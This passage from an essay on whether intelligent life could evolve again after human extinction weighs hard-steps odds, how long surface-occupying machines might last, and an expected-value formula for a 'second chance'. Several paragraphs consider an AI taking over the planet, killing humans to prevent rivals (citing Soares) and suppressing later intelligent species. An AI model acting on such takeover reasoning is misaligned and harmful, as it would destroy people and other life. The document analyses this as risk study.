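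Even if life began again within 200 million years, all its later evolution would have to happen again too. It would probably get no further than microbes before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

### If machines hold the surface

Machines that occupied the surface could also stop life from recovering there, even if they never harmed the microbes deep underground. Whether life returned would then depend on how long the machines lasted.

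To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, a system would need a chance of permanent failure below about 7 in 10 billion per year. Nobody has built anything close to that reliable. A superintelligence that could repair itself and keep copies in space might manage it, but this is speculative. If its chance of failing were 1% per million years, it would have less than a 1% chance of keeping control of the planet for 500 million years.

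Suppose it shut down after 10 million years and left the oceans and deep life in place. Weather and moving continental plates would eventually bury or break up its remains. If it had blocked the Sun and its collectors drifted apart, sunlight would return, but the planet might stay frozen until volcanic carbon dioxide melted the ice.

The delay itself would do little to the chance of intelligence evolving again unless the machines lasted for hundreds of millions of years. With four hard steps, that chance is proportional to the fourth power of the time left, so losing 10 million years out of a billion would lower it by about 4%, while losing 500 million would lower it by 94%. For shorter delays, what the machines had killed would matter more than how long they had stayed. If only deep microbes survived, the chance would be poor even without a delay.

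An AI that left for other stars could still obstruct life's return, either by coming back or by leaving something behind to stop rivals from appearing. Mills and colleagues mention a science-fiction idea in which an older species removes new ones as a gardener removes weeds. Soares argues that an AI would kill humans to stop them from building a rival. The same reasoning would apply to any intelligent species that evolved later, so the AI might let other life recover but not intelligent life. If it had taken the planet apart, no life could recover.

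### What a second chance is worth

People who study the long-term future care about these possibilities because most of what they value may lie ahead. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that the universe may not stay empty even if humanity dies out. Ord says the end of all life would be much worse than the end of humanity, partly because it would remove every individual who could ever live.

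One way to compare disasters is to multiply three numbers: the chance p that another intelligent species evolves in time, the chance r that it survives its own dangers, and the value v of its future relative to ours. Human extinction would then destroy a fraction 1 − prv of the value at stake. If all three numbers were one half, the possibility of a successor would make extinction 12.5% less bad. If only deep microbes survived and p were 1 in 15,000, the reduction would be under 0.01%, too small to affect priorities.

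The possibility of another civilisation evolving matters mainly when animals survive. A disease that killed only people might leave a real chance of this, while an AI that covered the planet with machines probably would not. This is a reason to worry more about the AI if the two seem equally likely to kill everyone.

There are reasons to keep even the larger figure low. A new species might find less coal, oil and rich ore than people did, although some of these would form again over a few hundred million years. It could also build a dangerous AI of its own. Nobody knows how good its future would be. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that future agents would probably care about many of the same things as we do, or about things we are neutral towards. That is more plausible for descendants of other apes than for whatever might evolve from methanogens.

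If intelligence evolves easily, it has probably appeared on many other planets, and losing it here would matter less on the scale of the universe. If it evolves only by extraordinary luck, it is unlikely to evolve on the Earth again. A second chance here would be worth most if intelligence evolves easily on planets like the Earth but such planets are very rare, a possibility that Kipping's result leaves open.
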